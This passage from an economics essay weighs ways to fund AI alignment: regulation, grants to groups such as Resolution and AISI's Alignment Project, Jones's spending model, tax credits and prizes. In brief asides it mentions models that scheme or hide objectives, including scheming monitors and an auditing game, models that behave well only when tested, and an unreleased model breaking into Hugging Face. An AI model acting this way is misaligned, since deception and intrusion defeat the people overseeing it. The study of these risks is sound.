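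The FRONTIER Act shows how hard the bargain is to strike. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. In November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed. Obernolte has not accepted her changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without him. That could unite Democrats behind the bill but lose the Republican support it needs.

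A narrow law looks achievable because incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection have supporters in both parties, and companies already do some of this under state law. A requirement to keep a shutdown switch also has Republican support, from Lieu's co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran. Trump might sign a narrow bill if it turned the accord into law or gave companies some relief from state rules. A ban on superintelligence or a general licensing system has little chance while he is president, unless a serious accident changes many votes.

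States will probably act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. The federal government repeatedly tried to block state AI laws in 2025, as the AI Now Institute recounts, but New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. If more states add audits or larger fines, developers will have a stronger reason to accept a strict federal law in exchange for uniform rules.

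### The case against heavy rules

Audits probably account for the smaller part of compliance costs. METR used $400,000 of computing credits, which would be 0.08% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, excluding staff costs. Delay can cost a developer far more, because it loses sales if approval holds back a useful model for months. The public also loses any benefits the model would have brought, including better defences against attacks.

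Rules can also direct safety spending to the wrong things. Suppose the law makes the developer in the model spend $461 million on precautions that work only half as well per dollar as those it would have chosen. The remaining risk is then 1% instead of 0.1%. A regulator can reduce this danger by setting a goal and letting developers choose how to reach it, but it then needs a way to tell whether they have. Detailed procedures are easier to check but go out of date faster.

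Another objection is that heavy rules protect large companies from competition. An industry leader can easily afford a legal department that costs $20 million a year, but the same expense may bankrupt a start-up. Current American laws address this by exempting smaller companies from their main duties. However, a small developer with a dangerous model may be the least able to pay for the damage. As training becomes cheaper, a threshold based on revenue or spending may miss more of the dangerous systems. A threshold based on tested abilities would fit the risk better if the tests were good enough.

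Large companies may also capture the regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. They employ most of the experts, supply much of the information and can offer officials better-paid jobs. They also draft legislation, as Anthropic has done, and spend heavily on politics. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025 to oppose state regulation and support friendly candidates.

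That spending weakens the claim that regulation simply benefits the industry, since its backers would hardly pay so much to defeat rules that helped them. It also shows that companies can use their influence to weaken or prevent rules, so going without a regulator doesn't protect against their power. Congress could make capture harder by charging developers a fee to fund auditors and having a public agency assign them, so that no auditor would depend on the company it inspects for its next contract. The agency would still have to compete with developers for people who understand the models, and developers can pay much more.

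## Public and charitable grants for alignment research

Safety rules can make developers use existing methods, but someone still has to invent better ones. Governments and charities can pay for this research directly through grants. They choose which researchers to fund, and the researchers publish their findings, which any developer can use.

Even a developer that pays for all the harm its systems cause has too little reason to do such research, because most of the benefit goes to its rivals, as in the five-developer example. It could try to sell a better method, but ideas are hard to sell, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962. Buyers want to see an idea before they pay for it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. A patent lets the developer disclose the method and still charge for it, but a rival that refuses to buy a licence keeps using a worse method, and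 the public bears the risk.

In the model, research is worth even more when developers do not pay for the harm. If each of the five developers has only $5 billion at stake, a method that doubles *k*, the effect of each unit of safety spending, lowers the sum of safety spending and society's expected loss from $2.16 billion to about $1.12 billion per developer. The total gain is more than $5 billion, but the discoverer's own costs fall by only $96 million. The case for government funding of research is therefore stronger when the government cannot pass a tax or a liability law.

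A grant raises *k* only if developers adopt the result. A developer with little to lose may ignore a method that makes its model slower or less useful.

### Work that developers leave undone

Researchers from the research group Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) founded the non-profit Resolution in June 2026. AISI is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Resolution's founders think that safety research inside AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. In such work, researchers try a technique and see whether the model behaves better, which may not tell them whether the technique will still work on a much more capable model.

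Resolution wants principled reasons to expect good behaviour in situations that researchers cannot control. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which underlie today's AI models. Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks either, but it hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Its founders say that all their bets could fail.

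Theory of this kind depends more on talented people than on a frontier model. Outsiders are also well suited to running independent tests, because a developer's employees may find it awkward to publish bad news about its products. Resolution's founders considered joining a developer but decided against it, partly because, they said, "We might need to yell" if they find only obstacles.

Other research is much harder to do from outside an AI developer. A researcher who wants to change how a frontier model is trained needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer may keep its newest model to itself for months. Resolution expects to need strong security before developers share such models with it. It plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, so a developer would still have to test whether Resolution's methods work at full scale. Unless grants for this sort of research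 come with access to frontier models, they will fund experiments on systems that matter less.

### Where the money has gone

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, less than 8% of the original applications. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and £27 million divided among 60 projects averages £450,000 each. Recipients can also get computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers.

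AISI describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. One of their questions is whether designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and what it forgets.
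- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model their training will produce.

The recipients have had their grants for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the results. In February AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but by August it said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. By then AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of the team that ran the project had helped to found Resolution, though AISI did not link this to the change of plan.

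Resolution now has several times as much money as the programme its founders left. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. It will give a small part of the base grant to other researchers. The conditions on the last $52 million limit the funder's loss if Resolution cannot find enough staff, but they reward growth, which is easier to verify than progress on alignment.

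Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme, described in its *Safeguarded AI*, to develop tools for formal verification. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Recipients named in ARIA's *Funded projects* include mathematicians and computer scientists in Tallinn, Manchester and Kent.

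ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop specialised AI for this work, but it cancelled the award in November 2025. It now funds teams that build critical software with machine-checked proofs, while a separate team tries to break each system. ARIA accepts applications continuously, reviews them every quarter and has teams work in eight-week cycles. Software with such proofs could limit the damage from a misaligned AI that tries to break into computers. It does less to align the AI itself, because nobody knows how to fully specify what people intend.

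A smaller fund supports safety research on groups of AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced in June 2026 that the company, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA were offering up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. Researchers had until 9 August to apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The fund concentrates on agents that belong to different owners and interact on shared networks. A developer that tests only its own agents can miss problems that arise from these interactions, and it has little reason to pay for research on other companies' agents.

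### American public money

The United States has spent little public money on alignment research. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy set up a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, which awarded about $11 million in its first round. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of up to $10 million and mainly evaluates models and develops standards. Increasing its budget would therefore improve measurement more directly than it would produce new alignment methods.

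In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Either would have given the centre's predecessor a permanent basis in law, but that Congress passed neither. Even if a law authorises a budget, Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year. A centre without secure funding will struggle to hire people whom developers also want.

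The US government has committed more money to using AI in science. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up discoveries in fields such as energy and materials by combining AI models with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. Within weeks the Department of Energy had announced more than $320 million of investment, at least 32 times the standards centre's annual budget. The mission could help alignment researchers if the laboratories gave them computing time, but improving a model's ability to design batteries, for example, does not in itself make the model better aligned.

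Private investment in AI is larger still. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP (*Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*), which is roughly $300 billion a year. The Alignment Project, the Resolution grant, Safeguarded AI and the multi-agent fund total about $285 million over several years, or roughly a thousandth of one year's investment. Developers also fund alignment research themselves, so the comparison understates total safety spending, but it does show how little of the work is independent of them.

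### How much would be enough

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out what a purely selfish population should pay to avoid being killed by AI. In his model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and reducing a risk that arises once, about ten years from now. If the disaster does not happen, she enjoys the rest of her life. Her best choice satisfies

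s/(1 − s) = η·δ·V

where *s* here is the share of income she spends on safety, *δ* is the risk that remains and *V* is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times average annual consumption. With *η* = 0.01 and *δ* = 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so she should spend nearly 1.8% of her income.

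For the full calculation Jones needs a curve that relates spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−αx)

This has the same exponential form as the model of the developer's choice, with *α* in place of *k*, but spending can remove only a fraction *φ* of the starting risk *δ0*. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

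| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
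| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective alignment research can justify less spending. If spending a year's GDP on research would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls, because people can reach an acceptable level of safety with less money. A developer with a better method cuts its spending for the same reason.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too low or spending did too little to reduce it. In the baseline, for instance, spending nothing would be best if only 10% of the risk could be removed, instead of 50%. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose,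 so they don't show that safety spending has a one-in-three chance of being useless. When he allowed starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The high figures come from the value placed on life and do not depend on concern for distant generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to guard against catastrophes.

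Lashkari mainly questions what the money would buy. Jones compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the cost was the economic activity that people gave up and the deaths were easy to identify. Lashkari argues that the AI risk is more speculative and the investment less clearly defined. He points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, while Jones takes that development as given. He also questions the surveys of AI researchers behind many risk estimates, because the framing of the questions may have influenced the answers.

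One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. That would pay each year for more than 8,000 programmes the size of the Alignment Project, which drew about 800 applications. No government could spend that much on alignment grants alone, so Jones's total would have to include other protection, such as defences against engineered diseases, and perhaps the income lost by developing AI more slowly.

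Funders have to decide whether the next grant is worth its cost. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a $160 million grant pays for itself by lowering the probability by 0.16 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.84%. If the disaster would kill every American, and each life is valued at $10 million, the grant needs to lower the probability by only about one in 20 million. Nobody could detect a change that small. The calculation supports a large budget, but it would justify almost any project that might help, so funders need another way to choose between projects.

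### Would the work have happened anyway?

A grant adds no research if the researchers would have done the same work without it. Economists call the share of funded work that would not have happened otherwise the grant's additionality. If that share is a quarter, each extra $1 million of research costs the funder $4 million.

ARIA, which describes its programmes as "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention"| has seen how quickly the answer can change.

 

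In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that he cancelled the £18 million award because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would arrive soon "by default". The cancellation saved most of the money, but up to five teams had already worked on full proposals for three and a half months.

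Funders can measure additionality by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell did this for small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, while larger follow-up grants had little effect. AISI could make a similar comparison by following the 41 shortlisted teams it did not fund.

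A grant is more likely to have high additionality if it funds theoretical research that no developer has planned than if it funds a safer way to train next year's chatbot, which a developer will probably pay for itself. Tax credits for developers have the same problem on a larger scale, since they can subsidize research that developers would have done anyway.

### People, speed and independence

Funding cannot quickly increase the number of experienced researchers. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of US government research spending went into higher salaries for scientists and engineers, because their number hardly changed in the short run. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse for others. It does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. If every large grant goes to an organisation with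 the same policy, funders will bid for the same few hundred people, so some of the money should pay for doctoral places and first jobs.

Grant programmes can also be slow compared with the technology. Under the timetable in AISI's *How to apply*, researchers had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit their first applications. The first awards came on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then a proposal to study a particular model could already have been out of date. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. Moving that fast is easier with well-known applicants, so a funder that always does so may overlook good ideas from strangers. Slow, open competitions do less harm to theoretical work, which does not depend on one model.

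Developers themselves finance part of this outside research. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also in the project's coalition. The AI Safety Fund has granted more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by developers. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that use a model's visible behaviour to detect whether it is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims.

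These contributions pay for research that would otherwise go unfunded, which helps correct the public-good problem. But a researcher who hopes for another grant, a job or early access to a model may avoid results that embarrass the sponsor. Pooling the money reduces this risk if people outside the companies choose the projects. AISI used expert reviewers and a moderation board for its final decisions.

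Charities can also have this conflict. Resolution expects large donations to the field from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors can fund critical research, but they would lose wealth if it persuaded governments to stop the companies' most profitable models. Public funding avoids this problem, although a government that wants its AI industry to grow may have a similar conflict.

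### The comparison with clean energy

Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments paid for research and later guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply, and the price of a panel has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s. Many companies now choose solar power because it is the cheapest option. If public money could also make safer AI methods the cheapest option, developers would adopt them out of self-interest, even where the law was weak.

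In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous model researchers who can improve either a clean technology or a dirty one. Researchers prefer whichever is already ahead, because an improvement to it sells in a larger market, so a dirty technology that starts ahead keeps its lead. A temporary subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Once the clean technology has caught up, researchers choose it without a subsidy, if it is a good enough substitute for the dirty one. The best policy combines the subsidy with a carbon tax, and delay makes it more expensive because the dirty technology continues to advance.

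Alignment has at least one success of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the sort they prefer. Researchers developed it partly as a safety method, and developers adopted it widely because it made their products much more useful, so it did not impose a safety tax. But that usefulness can also speed up the development of more powerful systems, and a method that makes answers more pleasing does not necessarily make a model trustworthy when nobody is checking.

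The comparison with solar power is weakest where it depends on buyers. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whether it comes from a solar panel or a coal plant, and buyers can easily check the price and the amount they used. They cannot readily tell an aligned model from one that merely behaves well in tests, so a safer model may not win customers even if it costs no more. Solar panels also became cheap largely because factories made so many of them, but selling more AI subscriptions does not make the theorems in alignment research easier to prove.

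Solar power also had about four decades to become competitive, and each panel that replaced some coal reduced emissions along the way. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and a half-finished proof may give no protection.

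## Tax credits, purchasing and prizes for developers

Even a well-funded outside group needs a developer to try its methods on the largest models. A government can also pay developers to do more safety work themselves. The usual instrument is a tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of what it spends on an approved activity from the tax it owes. In the model of the developer's choice, a credit leaves the potential loss *L* unchanged but lowers the price of safety spending *s*. At a credit rate of *c*, the developer minimises

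(1 − c)·s + L·p(s)

and stops spending when the remaining risk is (1 − c)/(k·L).

### What a credit buys

A developer with $5 billion to lose stops spending on safety once the risk falls to 2% if it pays the full price. With a 25% credit, each dollar of safety work costs it 75 cents, so it continues until the risk falls to 1.5%. The last two columns of the table show what the government pays if the credit covers all safety spending, and if it covers only spending above the $161 million the developer would spend without the credit.

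| Credit rate | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Cost if all spending qualifies | Cost if only the increase qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $161 million | 2% | – | – |
| 25% | $190 million | 1.5% | $47 million | $7 million |
| 50% | $230 million | 1% | $115 million | $35 million |
| 95% | $461 million | 0.1% | $438 million | $285 million |

A 25% credit on all spending costs the government $47 million and produces $29 million of new work. About $40 million of that cost subsidizes work the developer would have done anyway. A credit on only the increase in spending gives the developer the same incentive to spend an extra dollar, at about a seventh of the cost. Even the credit on all spending is a bargain in the model, because the new work reduces society's expected loss by $500 million.

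A subsidy alone would have to cover 95% of safety spending to raise it to the level society would choose, because the developer bears only a twentieth of the damage. But a developer that pays only 5 cents of each dollar has little reason to check whether a project is worth doing. With a 25% credit, a developer with only $500 million to lose would still spend nothing on safety.

A credit also doesn't stop a developer from releasing a system that leaves society worse off. The system from the discussion of strict liability, for example, earns $500 million before safety costs and is worth the same to society before counting harm. With a 95% credit, the developer takes the right amount of care, pays $23 million for it and expects to lose another $5 million in a disaster. That leaves it with $472 million, so it releases the system, even though society as a whole expects to lose $61 million.

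### The proposal for a 25% credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a credit to Republicans in Congress in March 2025 and asked them to include it in that year's budget package. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) attributes the choice of a tax credit to Republicans' lack of interest in new AI rules. The tax law Congress passed in July 2025 did not include the credit.

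Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) sets the rate at 25% and lists eight qualifying fields: alignment, safety, security, governance, transparency, fairness, data privacy, and research on how people and AI work together. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult technical agencies about definitions. The credit would expire after ten years, forcing Congress to review it.

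To get the credit, a developer would have to publish its findings, leaving out anything dangerous to disclose. This condition could do a lot of good, because every company could then use the subsidized research. But a developer that markets itself as safe might prefer to keep a discovery secret and give up the credit, which covers only a quarter of the research cost.

The developer would also have to maintain a public framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. This condition would change little for the leading developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such documents in 2025, and California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

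In Haykel's illustration, a fictional developer called Matrix earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes 25% of that spending, $10 million, as income on which Matrix would pay no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, this exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, whereas a $10 million tax credit would save it $10 million. The exemption therefore amounts to a subsidy of about 5% of the research spending. In the model, it would produce about $5 million of new safety work instead of $29 million. The formal proposal says "tax credit", so the example may be a slip, but a bill would have to specify whether it grants a credit or an exemption.

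The example also applies the 25% rate to all of Matrix's research spending. The proposal requires a developer to spend more than it did the year before, which Haykel says will keep the credit from subsidising existing work. But if Matrix spent $39 million last year and spends $40 million this year, it gets a $10 million credit for adding $1 million of research. A fast-growing developer will usually meet this requirement even without the credit.

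Crediting only the increase over the previous year would create a different problem. An extra dollar of research this year would earn 25 cents, but it would also raise next year's baseline and reduce next year's credit by 25 cents. The developer would gain only a year's interest, or about a cent. Congress made a similar mistake in 1981, when it based the first federal research credit on the increase over a company's average spending in the previous three years. It replaced that baseline in 1989. A safety credit would work better with a baseline that doesn't depend on a company's recent research spending, such as a fixed share of its revenue.

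### Credits for users, government contracts and awards

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose using the tax code more widely. They estimate that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. Their plan would offer a tax credit for safety research and tax benefits for customers who buy secure products. It would also take back benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the plan, describes additional tax surcharges for preventable risks, such as releasing a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure.

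Taking back a credit can punish a moderate failure, but it adds almost nothing to a developer's incentive to avoid a catastrophe. In the model, repaying $47 million would raise the developer's loss in a catastrophe from $5 billion to $5.047 billion. If the catastrophe bankrupted the company, the government would probably not recover the money.

In an article for a general audience, Arbel suggests a credit of, say, 10% on each token a customer buys from a certified system. Certification would cover things buyers cannot easily judge, including whether the model resists manipulation and avoids deceptive behaviour. The criteria would start simple and change once or twice a year. Arbel expects foreign developers to seek certification too, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency benefits.

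For a developer with $20 billion of revenue, all from certified products, the credit would cost the government up to $2 billion a year. That is more than six times the $300 million of extra safety spending that society wants in the model. The credit could still be worthwhile, because it rewards a safer product rather than a larger research budget. But once all the leading systems were certified, none would have a price advantage over the others, and the government would still be paying. The credit would also encourage people to use more AI, and it would not reward safer handling of an unreleased model, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

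Evidence on American appliance rebates is discouraging. Sébastien Houde and Joseph Aldy found in 2017 that about 70% of the people who claimed rebates under a federally funded programme would have bought an efficient appliance anyway. Another 15% to 20% had delayed their purchase by a few weeks to get the money.

Governments are also large customers. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give the safest developers priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. This would cost less than a tax credit if the government would have bought AI services anyway. It would also give officials considerable power over developers, and a department that wants fewer restrictions on a model could use that power to weaken safety.

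Arbel would also let developers patent safety methods if they license the methods to everyone on fair and equal terms. In the example with five developers that bear the full loss, the discoverer turns down the $500 million project because its own gain is only $246 million. If each of the other four paid it a royalty of $64 million, it would break even and they would each still gain $182 million.

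Patents work less well when developers do not pay for the harm. If each has only $5 billion at stake, the method saves each $96 million, so even royalties equal to the whole saving would not cover the project's cost. Patents would also be hard to enforce, because a patent holder cannot easily see how a rival trains a model in its own data centre. American courts reject patents on abstract ideas, which may exclude some alignment methods.

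Arbel's cheapest idea is public recognition, such as a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year and an official ranking of developers. His model is the Baldrige award for quality management, which carries no cash. A study for the government estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. He also cites a programme in which employers with good safety records fly a special flag at their worksites. Their injury rates are about half their industry's average, though part of that difference must arise because employers need good safety records to qualify. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that some worksites had kept their status in the programme after fatal accidents.

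Arbel argues that companies can game a tax credit but cannot reliably fake a top ranking. This is true only if the ranking measures the right thing, and developers already tune their models to do well on public tests.

### Paying for results

A prize pays whoever reaches a published target. In 1714, for instance, Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. With a prize, the government doesn't have to guess who will succeed or decide which expenses count as safety research, and it pays nothing for failure.

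With five developers that bear the full loss, a prize of just over $254 million would persuade one of them to undertake the $500 million project if success were certain. If the project had a 50% chance of success, the prize would have to exceed $754 million. Researchers have to finance the work until they win, which suits a large developer better than a university. Several teams may pay for the same research, though only one can collect the prize.

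An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or is in short supply, if it meets a stated standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children. But companies had already developed suitable vaccines, or nearly had, so the programme is better evidence about expanding production than about inventing something new.

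Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, paid for some companies' research and promised to buy doses. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had already begun development, so the project was not wholly due to the contract, but the contract reduced the risk of making doses early.

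The contract worked because a trial could show whether the vaccine prevented Covid-19. Pfizer gave about 43,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. Of the 170 cases of Covid-19 used in the main analysis, 162 occurred in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. Nobody can run a comparable trial to test whether an AI model would cause a catastrophe.

A prize could have a narrower target, such as detecting a model's hidden objective. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue one and challenged four teams to identify it, and three succeeded. A government could reward methods that do this reliably on models the contestants have never seen. The judges would know the right answers because they had planted the objectives, but a method that finds planted objectives might still miss one that arose by accident.

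### What earlier tax credits achieved

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 is the main precedent in Arbel's case for a research credit. It gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of human trials of drugs for rare diseases, and seven years of exclusive sales for each approved drug. Congress later cut the credit to 25%. Hundreds of these drugs have reached the market since the act passed. Arbel points out that pharmaceutical companies already had plenty of money before the act, so the credit must have changed where they spent it. He expects a safety credit to have the same effect on how research directors allocate engineers and chips.

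The number of approvals does not separate the effect of the credit from that of exclusive sales rights. Wesley Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) found a lasting increase in new clinical trials for more common rare diseases, but a much more limited effect for the rarest, where a successful drug would have few buyers. A partial credit may similarly encourage alignment research that makes a product more attractive to customers, but do little for work that only protects outsiders from a disaster.

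The United States also has an ordinary research tax credit. According to the Compute Law Blog, most technology companies use a version that pays 14% of qualifying research costs above half their average over the previous three years. A company whose qualifying costs stay the same therefore gets back 7% of them. Alignment research can qualify, but the credit does not favour it, because research that makes models more powerful can qualify too.

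Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence on research tax credits in 2000 and concluded that a dollar of credit produces roughly a dollar of additional research. That is more than the 61 cents in the model when all spending qualifies. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues later found a much stronger response among smaller British companies, which are more likely to be short of cash. Frontier developers are much larger, so the British result may not apply to them.

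### Product work under a safety label

The most serious objection to a safety credit is that developers would relabel ordinary product work. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts makes it safer and more useful to customers, so a developer would do much of this work anyway. If the developer in the model reclassified $200 million of such work, a 25% credit would pay it $50 million for nothing new. Relabelling could also create a false increase in safety spending over the previous year. The breadth of the eight fields makes relabelling easier, since a company could claim for privacy work that the law already requires.

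Arbel takes the problem seriously but thinks developers have little reason to cheat. He argues that they already spend as much as they want on capability, so it would be irrational to risk their reputation on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy to capability work.

This reply addresses the fear that a safety credit would secretly pay for more powerful models, but not the simpler worry that money would be wasted on relabelled work. Relabelling is easy because the same engineers do the same work and the accountants put it in a different category. The company can often defend the new label in good faith.

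Experience suggests that companies do respond this way. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a policy that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24% of the research that companies reported, though genuine research also rose. Critics of the Orphan Drug Act say that companies use a related trick, dividing a common disease into subtypes small enough to count as rare.

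Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would rely on audits and formal statements that the work is genuine. According to Narotzki's account of their 2025 draft, the government would begin with broad categories of spending that it can verify, such as tests against deliberate attacks, and refine them as the field develops. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel respond to demands for better measurements by arguing that waiting would favour spending on capability. They also acknowledge that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI.

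Faivre and Cen regard existing tax administration as an advantage, because governments already know how to assess and audit companies. An IRS auditor can check whether a developer paid a researcher's salary, but deciding whether the researcher's project was alignment or product development is much harder. The accounting firm PwC (2025) counted 14 federal court decisions on research credits since 2019, of which the government won 13. Most involved fairly small businesses and credits below $1 million, so they don't show that the government could win against a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

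Similar disputes arise wherever research is hard to separate from routine work. The Tax Adviser's *The R&D tax credit for architects and engineers* describes how architecture and engineering firms struggle to claim the credit because their work falls between applied science and technical design.

A technical agency could make it harder for developers to relabel existing work as alignment research by approving projects before developers claim tax credits for them. The Food and Drug Administration does this for orphan drugs, but it can apply a clear test, since a disease normally qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. An agency for AI would have to rely more on judgment, especially as scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with a model's general ability. It could reduce relabelling further by favouring research with little commercial value, because developers already do less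 of it.

### Very rich companies with little taxable profit

A credit of $47 million is tiny for a leading developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $47 million about every six hours. Executives may not reorganise research for a sum they barely notice, even though in principle a company of any size gains by doing more of something that has become cheaper.

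AI developers are clearly interested in larger tax benefits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the US to extend the 35% chip manufacturing credit to AI data centres. If Congress agreed, a 25% credit for safety research would compete with a larger subsidy for the infrastructure that makes models more powerful.

OpenAI also wants the Treasury to relax the ordinary research credit's rules on rented computers. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), a company can claim the credit for a rented computer only if the company is not the computer's "primary user". The rule prevents companies from renting their own machines back to themselves, but it may also exclude a developer that reserves part of a cloud provider's data centre for security. A safety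 credit that copied the rule could exclude much of the computing power that alignment research needs.

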